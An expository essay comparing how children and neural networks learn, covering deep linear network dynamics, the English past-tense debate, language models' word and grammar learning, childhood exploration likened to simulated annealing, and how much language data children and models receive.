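Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, worked out the whole course of learning for a *deep linear network*. This network multiplies its input by two layers of weights in turn and does nothing else. It receives an item, such as a canary, and predicts the item's properties, such as flying. Backpropagation adjusts both layers to reduce the squared error.

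For example, a dataset might describe a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own (flying, swimming, bark or petals). Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits this information into patterns. Each pattern links a group of items to a group of properties and has a strength, s. One pattern separates animals from plants, another separates the canary from the salmon, and another separates the oak from the rose. The animal–plant pattern is about 1.7 times as strong as the other two because more of the properties contribute to it.

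Starting from very small weights, the network learns each pattern along its own S-shaped curve:

a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

Here a is how much of the pattern the network has learned by time t, a₀ is its small starting value, and τ (tau) sets the time scale of learning and is larger when the learning rate is lower. The table gives the share of a strong pattern and of a weak pattern that the network has learned at various times when a₀ is 0.01.

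| Time | Strong pattern (s = 4) | Weak pattern (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5τ | 12% | 3% |
| 0.75τ | 50% | 4% |
| 1τ | 88% | 7% |
| 1.5τ | over 99% | 17% |
| 2.3τ | over 99% | 50% |
| 3.5τ | over 99% | 92% |

The network has half learned a pattern at time (τ/2s)·ln(s/a₀ − 1), which is about 0.75τ for the strong pattern and 2.3τ for the weak one. By the time it starts to make noticeable progress on the weak pattern, it has nearly finished learning the strong one.

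The curves are S-shaped because the two layers multiply. In the earlier two-weight example, the slope for each weight included the other weight, so both weights change slowly while they are tiny and speed each other up as they grow. The rate at which a changes is 2a(s − a)/τ. For the strong pattern, that is about 0.08/τ at the start and 8/τ at the half-way point, a hundred times faster, and it falls again as a approaches 4. Smaller starting weights lengthen only the wait before the climb. If a₀ were 0.0001, the weak pattern would reach half-way at 4.6τ instead of 2.3τ, but going from 10% to 90% would take 2.2τ in both cases. The result looks like a long period of no progress followed by a sudden change.

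Under the same assumptions, a network with a single layer of weights has learned half of every pattern by about 0.69τ, however strong the pattern is. Deep networks therefore learn patterns in order because of their depth, and the data determine which pattern comes first.

In data structured like a family tree, broader distinctions have stronger patterns. The network's internal representations therefore separate animals from plants first, then birds from fish, and finally one bird from another. This sequence, known as *progressive differentiation*, also produces temporary mistakes. In the four-item example, the network's prediction that a salmon can fly rises towards 0.5 once it has learned what animals have in common, and falls back to zero when it learns to tell the canary from the salmon. Saxe and colleagues compare this to children believing that worms have bones, a belief they can't have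 learned from looking at worms. A single-layer network never makes such mistakes under these assumptions.

The theory's assumptions are quite restrictive. The weights start small and random, learning is slow enough for many examples to go by before the weights change much, and the inputs are unrelated, so a canary looks no more like a salmon than like an oak. Infants, by contrast, can see that dogs look like cats, and they don't start with a blank brain. Even within the theory, *Exact learning dynamics of deep linear networks with prior knowledge* (Dominé, Braun and colleagues, 2023) solved the equations for other starting weights and found that some of them radically change the course of learning. The result doesn't depend on linearity, though, since earlier simulations of more realistic, nonlinear networks show much the same waves.

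### Infants' categories and first words

Some infant research fits the broad-to-fine order well. In 1993 Jean Mandler and Laraine McDonough gave infants under a year old a series of small models to handle. After handling several animals, the infants examined a vehicle for longer than a new animal, but after several dogs they showed no such interest in a rabbit. In 2000 Paul Quinn and Mark Johnson reported that two-month-olds distinguished pictures of mammals from pictures of furniture, but not cats from other mammals. They had also found this order in simulated networks.

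Other results are harder to reconcile with this pattern. Quinn and other colleagues had found in 1993 that three- and four-month-olds who had seen a series of cat photographs looked longer at a dog than at a new cat, which is a fine distinction for infants that young. One explanation is that infants can tell pictures apart by their visual details months before they know what kinds of thing the pictures show. If so, the two experiments measured different kinds of learning.

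Children's first words do not follow the broad-to-fine order. Children say "dog" before either "animal" or "poodle". Saxe and colleagues point out that naming comes later than the early distinctions, and that some names are more common than others. But people often learn middle-level categories first even in experiments that control how often each name occurs. The theory can also produce this result if members of different middle-level categories have opposite properties instead of unrelated ones. The middle-level patterns then become the strongest, and the network learns them first.

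This makes the theory more flexible but harder to test. It can explain why children learn either "dog" or "animal" first, depending on how similar things are to one another, so it makes a prediction only if researchers measure those similarities before they look at what children do.

### The past-tense dispute

The longest-running debate about the order of learning concerns English past tenses. Many children first use a few irregular forms correctly, such as "went" and "came". Later they sometimes say "goed" or "comed", and eventually they stop making these errors. Psychologists call this drop and recovery in accuracy a U-shaped curve. The traditional explanation was that children had discovered the rule "add -ed" and applied it too widely.

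In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland showed that a network with no explicit rule for forming the past tense could make the same errors. A single layer of adjustable weights connected its input, the sound of a verb's stem, to its output, the sound of the past tense. After each verb, an error-correcting rule closely related to the delta rule changed the weights. Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on ten common verbs, eight of them irregular, and it learned them well in ten passes. They then added 410 less common verbs, about four-fifths of them regular. The network started to add "-ed" to irregular verbs it had got right before, and gradually recovered over the next 190 passes. It also produced reasonable past tenses for many verbs that were not in its training set.

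The best-known objection in Steven Pinker and Alan Prince's 1988 critique was that the U-shape came from the sudden change in the training set. The network began to make errors when many regular verbs arrived at once, but children's vocabularies do not change like that. In the records of children's speech they examined, about half of the verbs were regular throughout. They also pointed to strange outputs, such as "membled" as the past tense of "mail", which no child would say. Because the network received only the sound of a verb, it could not give "ring" and "wring" different past tenses.

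Pinker and Prince proposed instead that children store irregular forms in memory and use a rule for everything else. A child says "goed" when memory fails to supply "went" in time. In 1992 Gary Marcus, Pinker and colleagues analysed more than 11,500 irregular past tenses from 83 children and found that the typical child made this error only about 2.5% of the time. This low rate fits occasional failures of memory. It also means the U-shaped dip in accuracy is much shallower than the textbook version, so a good model should rarely make the error.

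Later networks dealt with much of the criticism. In 1991 Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman trained networks with a hidden layer on a fixed set of artificial verbs. Individual verbs went from right to wrong and back to right even though the set never changed, because they competed for the same weights. Two years later they let the vocabulary grow gradually and obtained low error rates. Marcus disputed how closely this matched real children. The theory of deep linear networks also supports the point that temporary errors don't require a change in the data. It includes a proof that single-layer networks never make such errors, but the proof assumes unrelated inputs. Verbs overlap in sound, so it doesn't strictly cover the 1986 network.

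In 2018 Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell revisited the subject with a modern recurrent network, which reads and writes a word one sound at a time. It learned the irregular verbs in its training set almost perfectly, handled new regular verbs well, and no longer produced forms like "membled". But in 2019 Maria Corkery and colleagues found that copies of this network with different random starting weights gave quite different answers for invented verbs, and that on average they matched people's answers less well than an older rule-based model did. In 2025 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues tested whether a language model would add "-ity" or "-ness" to invented adjectives. Where English usage varies, comparison with similar stored words explained the model's choices better than rules did.

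Networks can learn the past tense without a built-in rule, so "goed" doesn't show whether a child has one. Theories with and without such a rule now both predict the error. The dispute is now about how often errors occur, which verbs they affect and how people form the past tense of invented words.

### Language models and children's milestones

In 2022 Tyler Chang and Benjamin Bergen trained several kinds of language model and recorded when each model learned each of more than 600 words from the CDI checklists. They counted a word as learned when the model's error in predicting it had fallen halfway from chance to its best level. The models learned frequent words first, much more so than children do. Toddlers say "ball" and "dog" long before "the", the most common word in English. Children learn words for concrete things early, but concreteness had a markedly different effect in the models.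 Both children and models were slower to learn words that tend to occur in long sentences.

The measure might have been at fault, since a model that predicts a word where it belongs may also predict it where it doesn't. In 2025 Filippo Ficarra, Cotterell and Alex Warstadt tried a range of other measures on small models, but none gave an order that correlated with children's. Models can still help predict when children learn words, as in work by Eva Portelance and colleagues cited in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026). But a model's output can be useful as one of several predictors even if the model doesn't learn words in the same order as children.

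Grammar gives a somewhat better match. In 2023 Linnea Evanson, Yair Lakretz and Jean-Rémi King trained 48 copies of GPT-2, a 2019 language model design, and tested them throughout training on 96 grammatical and semantic skills. They compared the results with the speech of 54 children aged 18 months to 6 years. The copies acquired skills in a consistent order, but only some of the stages matched the children's. The copies also learned the skills in parallel, and even the skills they mastered last improved from the first steps of training. Simple sentences are shorter and more common than sentences with relative clauses, so almost any learner would probably master them first.

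Evanson, Bulteau and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Language in the Developing Brain*, looked for a similar order in the brain. They used recordings from more than 7,400 electrodes implanted in 46 children, teenagers and adults with epilepsy, who listened to an audiobook of *The Little Prince*. Signals related to speech sounds were already present in the auditory areas of two- to five-year-olds. Slower signals related to whole words appeared only in older participants, in areas that combine information from several senses. Language models followed a similar path during training, developing some representations that matched only adult brains. This comparison is closer than one based on checklists because it concerns internal activity. However, it compares different people of different ages, and a similar sequence of representations could result from different ways of changing synapses.

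Children gradually get faster at recognising words. In data that Frank and Zettersten combined from 2,555 English-learning children, recognition time followed a power law, so doubling a child's age reduced the time by the same proportion whether from one to two or from two to four. Athletes and typists improve with practice in a similar way. Children who recognised words quickly at the start of a study later learned new words faster, but Frank and Zettersten found no link between how much a child's speed improved and how much the child's vocabulary grew. The curve comes mostly from comparing children of different ages, and they leave open how recognition time changes within a single child.

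### Simple answers before complex ones

In the laboratory, adults can learn a new task in an afternoon while researchers record every example they see and every answer they give. This allows a much closer comparison with networks.

The simplest thing a learner can do is ignore the input and give the best average answer. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) proves that deep linear networks start this way if they have *bias terms*, adjustable numbers added to a unit's activity whatever the input. The researchers also trained people for three days to remember which plants grew on which planets. At first, people chose the common plants too often, even for planets where those plants did not grow, and the networks made the same mistake. Chang and Bergen found that their language models likewise learned how common each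 word was before they learned to take the preceding words into account.

Linear networks without bias terms skipped this early phase in the same task, so it isn't inevitable, which makes the match with people more interesting. But the human results also raise a problem for the theory of progressive differentiation, because the phase was shorter in people than in deep networks and looked more like the behaviour of single-layer networks. Rubruck and colleagues warn that networks and people learn on such different timescales that they are difficult to compare precisely.

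Gradient descent also starts by ignoring how features vary together. If all the weights are zero, the first step changes each weight according only to how well its own feature predicts the answer. Suppose one feature has a correlation of 0.8 with the answer, and three weaker features have a correlation of 0.5 each. After the first step, the weak features together outweigh the strong one by 1.5 to 0.8. But if the weak features have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, they carry mostly the same information. If each also has a correlation of 0.4 with the strong feature, the best final weights are about 0.71 for the strong feature and 0.23 for the three weak ones combined.

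*Human learning follows the dynamics of gradient descent* reports a test of this shift from several weak clues to a single strong one. A simple network and half of the human participants relied on the weak clues early and later moved towards the strong one. This pattern is unusually specific to gradient descent, because a learner who looked for the best clue from the start would skip the first stage. But the other half of the participants did not show that stage, so the result describes at most how some people learned this task.

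People and networks also learn simple rules before complex ones. In *From simple to complex*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 87 people to sort pictures of bees into good and bad by wing length, body pattern and number of legs. One feature alone gave the right answer for most of the bees, but not all. Both people and networks were quicker to learn the right answers for bees that fitted a one-feature rule than for the rest. People also kept relying on their early rule when the experimenters later hid one of the features.

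*Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, used eight pictures of bugs. Six followed a one-feature rule and two were exceptions. One group of 63 people saw the same mixture throughout. In their first 48 trials they got only 44% of the exceptions right, which is worse than guessing, because they were applying the rule to bugs that broke it. The researchers then trained one network for each person on the same sequence of trials, and all 63 networks also fell below chance on the exceptions. This resembles "goed", but here the proportion of exceptions never changed. The match is partly by design, since the researchers had chosen the networks' learning rate, noise and rate of random errors to fit people's average accuracy.

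### Sudden discoveries

Some psychologists reject the comparison with gradient descent because people often learn rules all at once. Averages can hide this. If ten people jump from 50% to 100% correct at ten different moments, their average rises steadily. Smith and Ell (2015), in *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, avoided this problem by lining up participants' results at the moment they each began to do consistently well. Participants had to sort images into two groups by a simple rule about one feature. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to about 96% within six trials.

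Lining up the data like this can make a jump look bigger than it was, because it picks out a bad block of trials followed by a good one. Smith and Ell simulated learners with known abilities and found that this effect was negligible for changes as large as those in people. They then tested two leading models of category learning that adjust their numbers gradually, one that compares new items with remembered examples and one that looks for rules. Across thousands of settings, the models also appeared to jump, but the statistical effect accounted for nearly all of the apparent jump. With the settings that best fitted people, the example-based model could already get more than 90% right when Smith and Ell froze it just before its apparent jump. They concluded that "humans descend no gradient in rule-based tasks".

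That conclusion goes beyond the evidence, which covers only those two models. A deep network can change abruptly even when each training step is small. In *Abrupt and spontaneous strategy switches emerge in simple regularised neural networks*, Löwe, Touzo and colleagues (2024) gave 99 people and 99 networks a task with a hidden shortcut. Participants had to judge which way coloured dots were moving, which was sometimes very hard to see. Partway through, without any announcement, the colour of the dots began to indicate the correct answer. About half of the participants suddenly became much more accurate, at different times.

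The networks produced the same mixture of sudden switches, long delays and failures to switch. In the simplest version, each input passed through a *gate*, an adjustable number that multiplied its weight. A penalty pushed the gates of useless inputs towards zero, so colour had almost no effect while it was uninformative. When colour became useful, random noise in the updates let the network start learning about it even though its gate was nearly closed. Once the network had learned enough, the gate and the weight strengthened each other and behaviour changed quickly. Löwe and colleagues chose these features because they seemed likely to cause sudden changes, and do not claim that the brain has them. Even so, their networks show that an abrupt improvement does not rule out gradient descent. Similarly, the smooth word-recognition curves do not establish gradient descent, because they might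 be averages of many small jumps.

### What a matching order proves

A child and a network may learn things in the same order because of what they learned from. The deep linear network learns the strongest pattern in its data first. A statistician who checked one pattern at a time, and accepted each only when there was enough evidence, would also find the difference between animals and plants before the difference between canaries and salmon, without following a gradient. Shah and colleagues point out that similar learning curves are only a correlation and do not establish a shared mechanism. They recommend changing the training and checking whether the order changes as predicted.

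Three- and four-month-old infants looked longer at a dog after seeing cats, but not at a cat after seeing dogs. Networks trained on measurements of the same photographs showed the same asymmetry, because the dogs varied more and most of the cats fell within the dogs' range. In 2004 Robert French, Denis Mareschal, Martial Mermillod and Paul Quinn used pictures in which the cats varied more than the dogs. Simulations with the networks predicted that the asymmetry would reverse, and it did in new groups of infants.

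The 2026 bug study did something similar with 1,027 adults. Before the main task, some practised a one-feature rule on a different set of bugs, while others practised a rule that combined two features. Networks given the one-feature practice had internal activity that varied along roughly one dimension, compared with almost three after the two-feature practice, and they then did slightly worse on the exceptions. Rubruck and colleagues predicted the same effect in people. When rule-following bugs and exceptions were mixed together, 42% of the people with one-feature practice had mastered both by the end of training, compared with 51% of the others. The one-feature group also gained more from easy-to-hard teaching, as the networks had.

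These tests are better evidence than a matching order, because the predictions could have failed, but the results still fit several learning procedures. For example, a learner who stored every picture and compared new ones with them would also be affected by how much the cats and dogs varied. In the bug study, the researchers froze the networks' first layer of weights, which removed the effect of earlier practice on the benefit of easy-to-hard teaching. They could not do that to people, so they relied on indirect signs such as reaction times. Despite the close match, their paper states that biological systems do not learn by gradient descent.

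## Development compared with stochastic optimisation

Children try out more possibilities than adults and settle on an answer more slowly. Some psychologists compare growing up to simulated annealing, a computer search that begins with large random moves and gradually makes smaller ones. The best-known supporter of this idea is Alison Gopnik, who gave a 2015 talk called *Childhood Is Evolution’s Way of Performing Simulated Annealing*.

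Simulated annealing and gradient descent are different methods, although articles on child development often mention them together. A study of 281 people found that their ways of exploring changed quickly in childhood and then levelled off, much as an optimisation algorithm does. But in a separate test that used gradient descent itself, a reported match with infants disappeared when the researchers did a larger study.

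### Annealing and gradient descent

Simulated annealing is named after a process in metalworking, where heating a metal and then cooling it makes it more robust. The algorithm holds one candidate solution at a time. At each step it tries a random neighbour, meaning a slightly different solution, and moves there if the neighbour is better. If the neighbour is worse by an amount d, it moves there with probability exp(−d/T), where T is a *temperature* that starts high and falls as the search goes on.

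For example, suppose there are five solutions in a row with losses of 3, 2, 3, 1 and 2. A search that starts at the second one is at a *local optimum*, because both neighbours are worse, even though the fourth solution is better. To get there, the search has to pass through the third, which is worse by 1. At a temperature of 1, it accepts that step 37% of the time, but at 0.2 only 0.7% of the time. A search that starts hot and cools slowly will probably end at the fourth solution.

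Plain gradient descent would stay in the first dip, since the slopes on both sides lead back to the bottom. SGD's random batches sometimes move it uphill. Engineers usually lower the learning rate during training, which makes these random movements smaller but also shrinks the useful part of each step, because the learning rate multiplies the whole step. In annealing, a lower temperature leaves the size of the proposed moves unchanged and only makes the algorithm less likely to accept bad ones.

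Annealing also works without calculating a slope, comparing only the loss before and after each change. *Helpless infants are learning a foundation model*, a review that compares infancy with pretraining, points out that Gopnik's theory makes no prediction about the learning mechanism. Evidence for the theory would therefore not show that children's brains follow a gradient.

### When children learn more than adults

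Gopnik (2020), in *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*, argues that a long, protected childhood lets people explore before they have to look after themselves. The best evidence comes from a few tasks in which children do better than adults. In one, both children and adults began by assuming that single blocks set off a "blicket machine". The experimenters then showed them that the machine needed a combination of blocks, and gave them an ambiguous set of new blocks to try. Children tended to put the right combinations on the machine, but adults did not.

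In another task, some blocks earned rewards and others caused losses. The blocks that caused losses combined two features, such as being black and striped. After one loss, adults tended to avoid every block that shared one of the features, so they never found out that most of those blocks were safe. Preschoolers kept trying all the blocks and learned the rule.

Adults might do worse than children because they know more. Gopnik, Griffiths and Lucas raised this possibility in *When Younger Learners Can Be Better or at Least More Open Minded* (2015), alongside the idea that young minds are inherently more exploratory. Suppose an adult thinks there is a 1% chance that a machine needs combinations, and a child thinks there is a 25% chance. If both see evidence ten times as likely under the combination rule, Bayes' rule raises the adult's estimate to 9% and the child's to 77%, so the child reaches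 the right answer without any extra randomness.

Adolescents are a problem for the idea of a single temperature that falls with age. On the blicket task, teenagers, like adults, were much less likely than younger children to infer the unusual rule. But when they had to explain why people behaved as they did, they were as flexible as preschoolers and more flexible than school-age children. Annealing can include reheating, and Gopnik, in *Exploration vs. Exploitation*, notes that some of the most effective algorithms repeat the cycle of heating and cooling. However, if the temperature can rise again at any age and for any subject, the theory rules out very little. According to *Development of Elective Flexibility and Related Cognitive Functions Across Three Cultures*, there are also conflicting findings on how willingness to switch strategies changes with age, probably because studies have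 used such different tasks, populations and measures.

### A test from age 5 to 55

Giron, Ciranka and colleagues (2023) made the comparison measurable in *Developmental changes in exploration resemble stochastic optimization*. They had 281 participants play a game in which they tried to collect as many rewards as they could from an 8×8 grid of hidden values. Each round began with one tile revealed, and participants then made 25 choices, each time opening a new tile or returning to one they had seen. Nearby tiles had similar rewards, so participants could use a good tile as a clue to where others might be.

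The researchers fitted a model with three adjustable numbers to each person's choices. The first, λ (lambda), measures *generalisation*, which is how far a reward on one tile affects what the person expects elsewhere. In the model, two tiles d steps apart have a similarity of exp(−d²/2λ²). For tiles two steps apart, this is 0.14 when λ is 1 and 0.61 when λ is 2.

The second number, β, is *uncertainty-seeking*. A tile's value is its expected reward plus β times the uncertainty about that reward. Suppose a familiar tile has an expected reward of 30 and an uncertainty of 2, while an unopened one has an expected reward of 25 and an uncertainty of 10. When β is 0.5, the familiar tile has the higher value, 31 compared with 30. When β is 1, the unopened tile does, with 35 compared with 32. The third number, τ, is *randomness*. When τ is close to zero, the person nearly always picks the tile with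 the highest value, and as it rises, the choices get closer to chance.

All three numbers changed quickly in childhood and showed no clear change after that.

| Parameter | Change in childhood | Age when it levels off | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation (λ) | Rises | 13 | 8 to 20 |
| Uncertainty-seeking (β) | Falls | 9 | 7 to 11 |
| Randomness (τ) | Falls | 8 | 7 to 9 |

So children become less random with age. Adults' numbers were also more alike than children's, as if people were converging on a similar strategy from different starting points.

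To compare this path with an algorithm's, Giron and colleagues simulated the game for a million combinations of the three numbers and recorded the average reward for each. They then ran two search algorithms over these combinations, starting from the values they had estimated for five- and six-year-olds and treating the number of steps as a stand-in for age. The algorithms were simulated annealing and *stochastic hill climbing*, which compares all the neighbouring combinations and picks one at random, with better ones becoming more likely as the temperature falls. This temperature controls the search for a strategy and is separate from τ, which is part of the strategy. They tried each algorithm with three cooling schedules.

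Hill climbing came closest to the human path when its temperature fell as 1/(1 + i), where i is the number of steps taken. This algorithm also earned the most reward. The two paths separated at around ages 14 to 17, and adults ended up with less generalisation and less uncertainty-seeking than the algorithm. They still earned about as much, and no algorithm did reliably better than participants aged 25 to 55. Giron and colleagues suggest that people may avoid strategies that take more mental effort for little extra reward.

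The adults' success doesn't necessarily mean that people search for strategies better than algorithms do. Every algorithm searched for the best settings of the same model, within a range based on the participants' own values. If adults were already near the best settings, no algorithm could have beaten them by much. Their score also doesn't show how they reached their settings.

The levelling off is also weak evidence, because children's height levels off and growth is not thought to be a search. Giron and colleagues call hill climbing a discrete counterpart of SGD, but it checks every neighbour instead of calculating a slope. This is feasible with three parameters, which give at most 26 neighbours, but not with billions of weights. The study therefore describes how three behavioural parameters change with age, and it leaves open what happens at the synapses.

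The data also come from different people at different ages, so here too a smooth average could hide sudden changes in individual children. Following the same children for years would reveal such changes, but the children would also get better at the game through practice, and Giron and colleagues warn that the effects of practice would be hard to separate from development.

One result fits poorly with Gopnik's account. Five- and six-year-olds explored fairly systematically: they opened more new tiles than random clicking would have, and they preferred tiles next to the previous one. But they earned less than older participants, and the best tile they found was usually worse. In the two youngest groups, the average reward fell as a round went on. Exploring more had helped preschoolers in the block task because the obvious rule was wrong, whereas on this grid the obvious approach, staying near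 good tiles, worked well.

Giron and colleagues reply that children may be learning about the world in general, not just one game. Their model was also worse at predicting young children's choices, so some of the apparent randomness may be strategies that the model doesn't include. *Developmental Changes in Learning*, a review of such models, notes that researchers can interpret a high randomness value as either noise or deliberate exploration.

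### Infants, networks and falling blocks

Unlike the grid study, which Eric Schulz also worked on, *Stochastic Gradient Descent Captures How Children Learn About Physics* used gradient descent on a network's weights. Schulze Buschoff, Schulz and Binz (2022) trained the network on 100,000 short computer-generated videos of two blocks in a grey room. The network kept a compressed summary of the frames so far and used it to predict the next ones. The researchers trained it with Adam, a common refinement of SGD, and divided the learning rate by ten every 50 epochs.

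They then borrowed the looking-time method from infant research. For each of four rules about when a block stays up, they made one video that followed the rule and one that broke it. After every epoch, they measured how much more the network's summary had to change when it saw the video that broke the rule than when it saw the one that followed it. They called this difference surprise and fitted a straight line to its growth over training.

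| What the rule takes into account | Age at which infants use it | Slope of the line |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the blocks touch | 3 months | 0.390 |
| Whether one is on top of the other | 5 months | 0.261 |
| How much they overlap | 6.5 months | 0.170 |
| How the block's shape spreads its weight | 12.5 months | 0.059 |

The slopes fell in the same order as infants learn the rules, and the paper concluded that the network had learned as children do. A year later, *The Acquisition of Physical Knowledge in Generative Neural Networks* (2023), by the same three researchers, reported the opposite. They used the same type of network but made 80 pairs of videos for each rule and counted the share of pairs in which the impossible video was more surprising in most frames. The network learned three of the four block rules at about the same rate. It did second best on the shape rule, which infants learn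 last.

They also added two other kinds of event. In *occlusion* videos, an object passed behind a pair of columns that were sometimes joined at the top or bottom, and the network learned all three rules about when it should reappear at about the same time. This is only weak evidence of a mismatch, because infants learn these rules within about a month of each other. In *collision* videos, an object rolled down a hill and hit another. Infants at first expect the second object to move equally far whatever the objects' sizes, and at around eight months they think tall objects won't move at all. The network made neither mistake at any point in training.

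The conclusion about the blocks probably changed because the scoring changed. The new measure of surprise is unlikely to be the cause, because the 2023 paper repeated the block analysis with the old measure and found only slight differences. But the 2022 slopes showed how large the surprise became, not when the network learned a rule. If a network learns two rules at the same moment, but breaking the first changes what happens in the video much more, surprise will grow more for the first rule. Its line will be steeper, so the network will seem to have learned that rule earlier. The 2022 study also had only one pair of videos for each rule, so a peculiarity of a single video could have affected the order.

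Schulze Buschoff and colleagues also tested the idea that children's knowledge becomes more complex with age. They compared fully trained networks whose summaries could hold different amounts of information, and these did not reproduce the infants' order either. Yet in 2019 Binz and Dominik Endres had reproduced that order for blocks and occlusion, using simpler networks, simpler pictures and training data labelled with the right answers. The result therefore depends on the network and on what it learns from. For instance, most of the tall things that babies bump into are walls and furniture, which don't move, and the 2023 network had no such experience. The 2023 result counts against this network as a model of infants, but it doesn't rule out that another learner using gradient descent could develop in the same order as they do.

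Video models have improved a great deal since then. In 2025 Quentin Garrido, Yann LeCun and colleagues at Meta reported that a model trained on ordinary videos could often tell possible events from impossible ones. They did not test whether the model had learned in the same order as infants.

### Changes of strategy within a session

More recent work looks at how people adjust their strategy during a single experiment. In *Human Strategy Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning Resembles Policy Gradient Ascent*, Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues analysed four tasks in which people repeatedly chose between options with unknown rewards. A *policy gradient* is the slope of the expected reward with respect to each number that defines a strategy. Policy gradient ascent changes those numbers in the direction that increases expected reward, which is gradient descent with the sign reversed. Engineers use the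 same idea to train language models by reinforcement learning.

*DynamicRL* (2025) uses a trained neural network to estimate people's strategies after every choice, because the strategies cannot be observed directly. It tracks three numbers: how much a new reward changes a person's expectations, how consistently the person picks the better option, and how strongly the person tends to repeat the last choice. In one task, people had six free choices between two options. Over those choices, each new reward changed their expectations less, and their choices became more consistent and more repetitive. This resembles cooling, but it happened over a few choices rather than over childhood.

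Across the four tasks, people's numbers tended to change in ways that raised the expected reward, and the changes lined up with the policy gradient. They lined up more closely with the best direction where the slope was steeper. Models of planning make a similar assumption. One in *Individual differences in the cognitive mechanisms of planning strategy discovery* (2025) represents a person's way of planning as a set of weights and assumes that people improve it by gradient ascent.

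A small change that raises the reward will be partly aligned with the gradient, whatever produced it. The gain is roughly the sum of each slope times the change in the corresponding number. Suppose the slopes are 2 and 1, and a person changes the first number by −0.1 and the second by +0.3. The gain is −0.2 + 0.3 = 0.1, so the change is partly aligned with the gradient even though the first number moved the wrong way. Someone who tried small variations and kept the ones that worked would also show this pattern, and would probably do better where the slope was steep, because the differences in reward would be easier to notice.

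The finding also depends on whether the three numbers describe people well. *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues, 2026) questions the common assumption that people summarise past rewards in a few gradually changing values. If people draw on richer memories when they choose, fitting a model without those memories may make their effect look like a change of strategy.

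## How much data children and models need

By the age of twelve, a child has heard roughly 24 to 84 million words. Developers now train large language models on tens of trillions of tokens. Gradient descent does learn less from each word than a brain does, as many people conclude from these figures, but how much less depends on the child, the model and especially the ability being compared. A network trained on about as many words as a child hears can tell grammatical English sentences from ungrammatical ones almost as well as adults can, but it needs many times more text before it can learn a new task from a few examples.

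### Words heard and tokens read

Researchers estimate how many words children hear by recording samples of their days and scaling up. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) uses a range of 2 to 7 million words a year, including overheard speech. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) gives a wider range, from about 100,000 words a month for children who hear little speech to about a million for those who hear the most. Multiplying these rates by age gives the following totals.

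| Age | At 100,000 words a month | At 2–7 million words a year | At 1 million words a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (around the first sentences) | 2.4 million | 4–14 million | 24 million |
| 5 | 6 million | 10–35 million | 60 million |
| 12 | 14 million | 24–84 million | 144 million |

Reading adds to this later. Frank estimates that someone who reads two or three books a week takes in about 10 million extra words a year, and puts the upper bound for a literate 20-year-old at about 400 million words.

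Measurement error explains only part of the tenfold spread. Homes and cultures also differ in how much people talk around children, and even more in how much they talk to them. Yet children at the low end still learn to speak, and Frank points out that they can also learn the rules of a new board game at school. The smallest totals are therefore the best evidence of how little language a child needs.

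The amount of data used to train language models has grown quickly. Google trained BERT on about 3 billion words in 2018. Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens in 2023, and Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on 36 trillion in 2025. Many companies no longer publish a figure. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) estimates that current frontier models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

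The ratio of a model's training text to the language a child hears can be a few thousand or a million, depending on which two figures are compared. In the next table, a token is assumed to be about three-quarters of an English word.

| Words the model read, for each word the person took in | Keen reader aged 20 (400 million) | Child of 12, high estimate (84 million) | Child of 12, low estimate (24 million) |
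|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (2 trillion tokens) | 4,000 | 18,000 | 63,000 |
| Qwen 3 (36 trillion tokens) | 68,000 | 320,000 | 1.1 million |

Published ratios vary for the same reason. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* describes a trillion words as 1,000 times what a 13-year-old has experienced, which implies a billion words. With the more usual figure of 100 million, the ratio would be 10,000. Patel assumes about 200 million tokens by adulthood and describes the gap as close to a millionfold. That is right for a model trained on 200 trillion tokens, but the ratio for one trained on 10 trillion is 50,000.

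These ratios don't measure data efficiency, which is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level. Qwen 3's training text covered more than a hundred languages, as well as mathematics and computer code, and no child learns all that. A fair comparison has to hold either the level reached or the amount of data fixed.

### Training on a child's share of words

BabyLM, a yearly competition that began in 2023, limits how much text entrants can use to train a model. The limit is either 100 million words, rounded up from the total a child has heard by age twelve, or 10 million, about what a child hears in the first two to five years of life. The text differs somewhat from what children hear. Film subtitles made up 31% of the first 100-million-word collection and speech to children only 5%, because researchers had transcribed fewer than 10 million words of such speech. By 2025 the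 organisers had raised the share of child-directed speech to 29%.

The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. In the first round, Warstadt and colleagues received 162 models from 31 teams. The winner, ELC-BERT, got 85% of the pairs right after training on 100 million words, and a version trained on 10 million words got 80%. Llama 2, trained on 2 trillion tokens, got 84%. The best entry on this test scored only about three points below people.

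ELC-BERT also beat Llama 2 on the overall score, 0.74 to 0.71, and the organisers reported that it had outperformed models trained on trillions of words. This win is less impressive than it sounds, because the lead came mostly from a test of inductive bias (0.47 to 0.26), which checks whether a model prefers a grammatical or a superficial explanation of ambiguous examples. Llama 2 was ahead on a set of language-understanding tasks, 0.84 to 0.78, even though it only saw examples in its input, while ELC-BERT was trained further on each task. The grammar result is more solid, and it shows that a network can learn most of what BLiMP tests from no more words than a child hears.

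Repeated passes over the same text did not count towards the word limit, however, so a model could read each sentence far more often than any child would hear it. The organisers later noticed that more passes gave better results. In the 2025 round, they capped the total number of words read, including repeats, at ten times the word limit. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) explains that dozens or hundreds of repetitions are implausible for a child.

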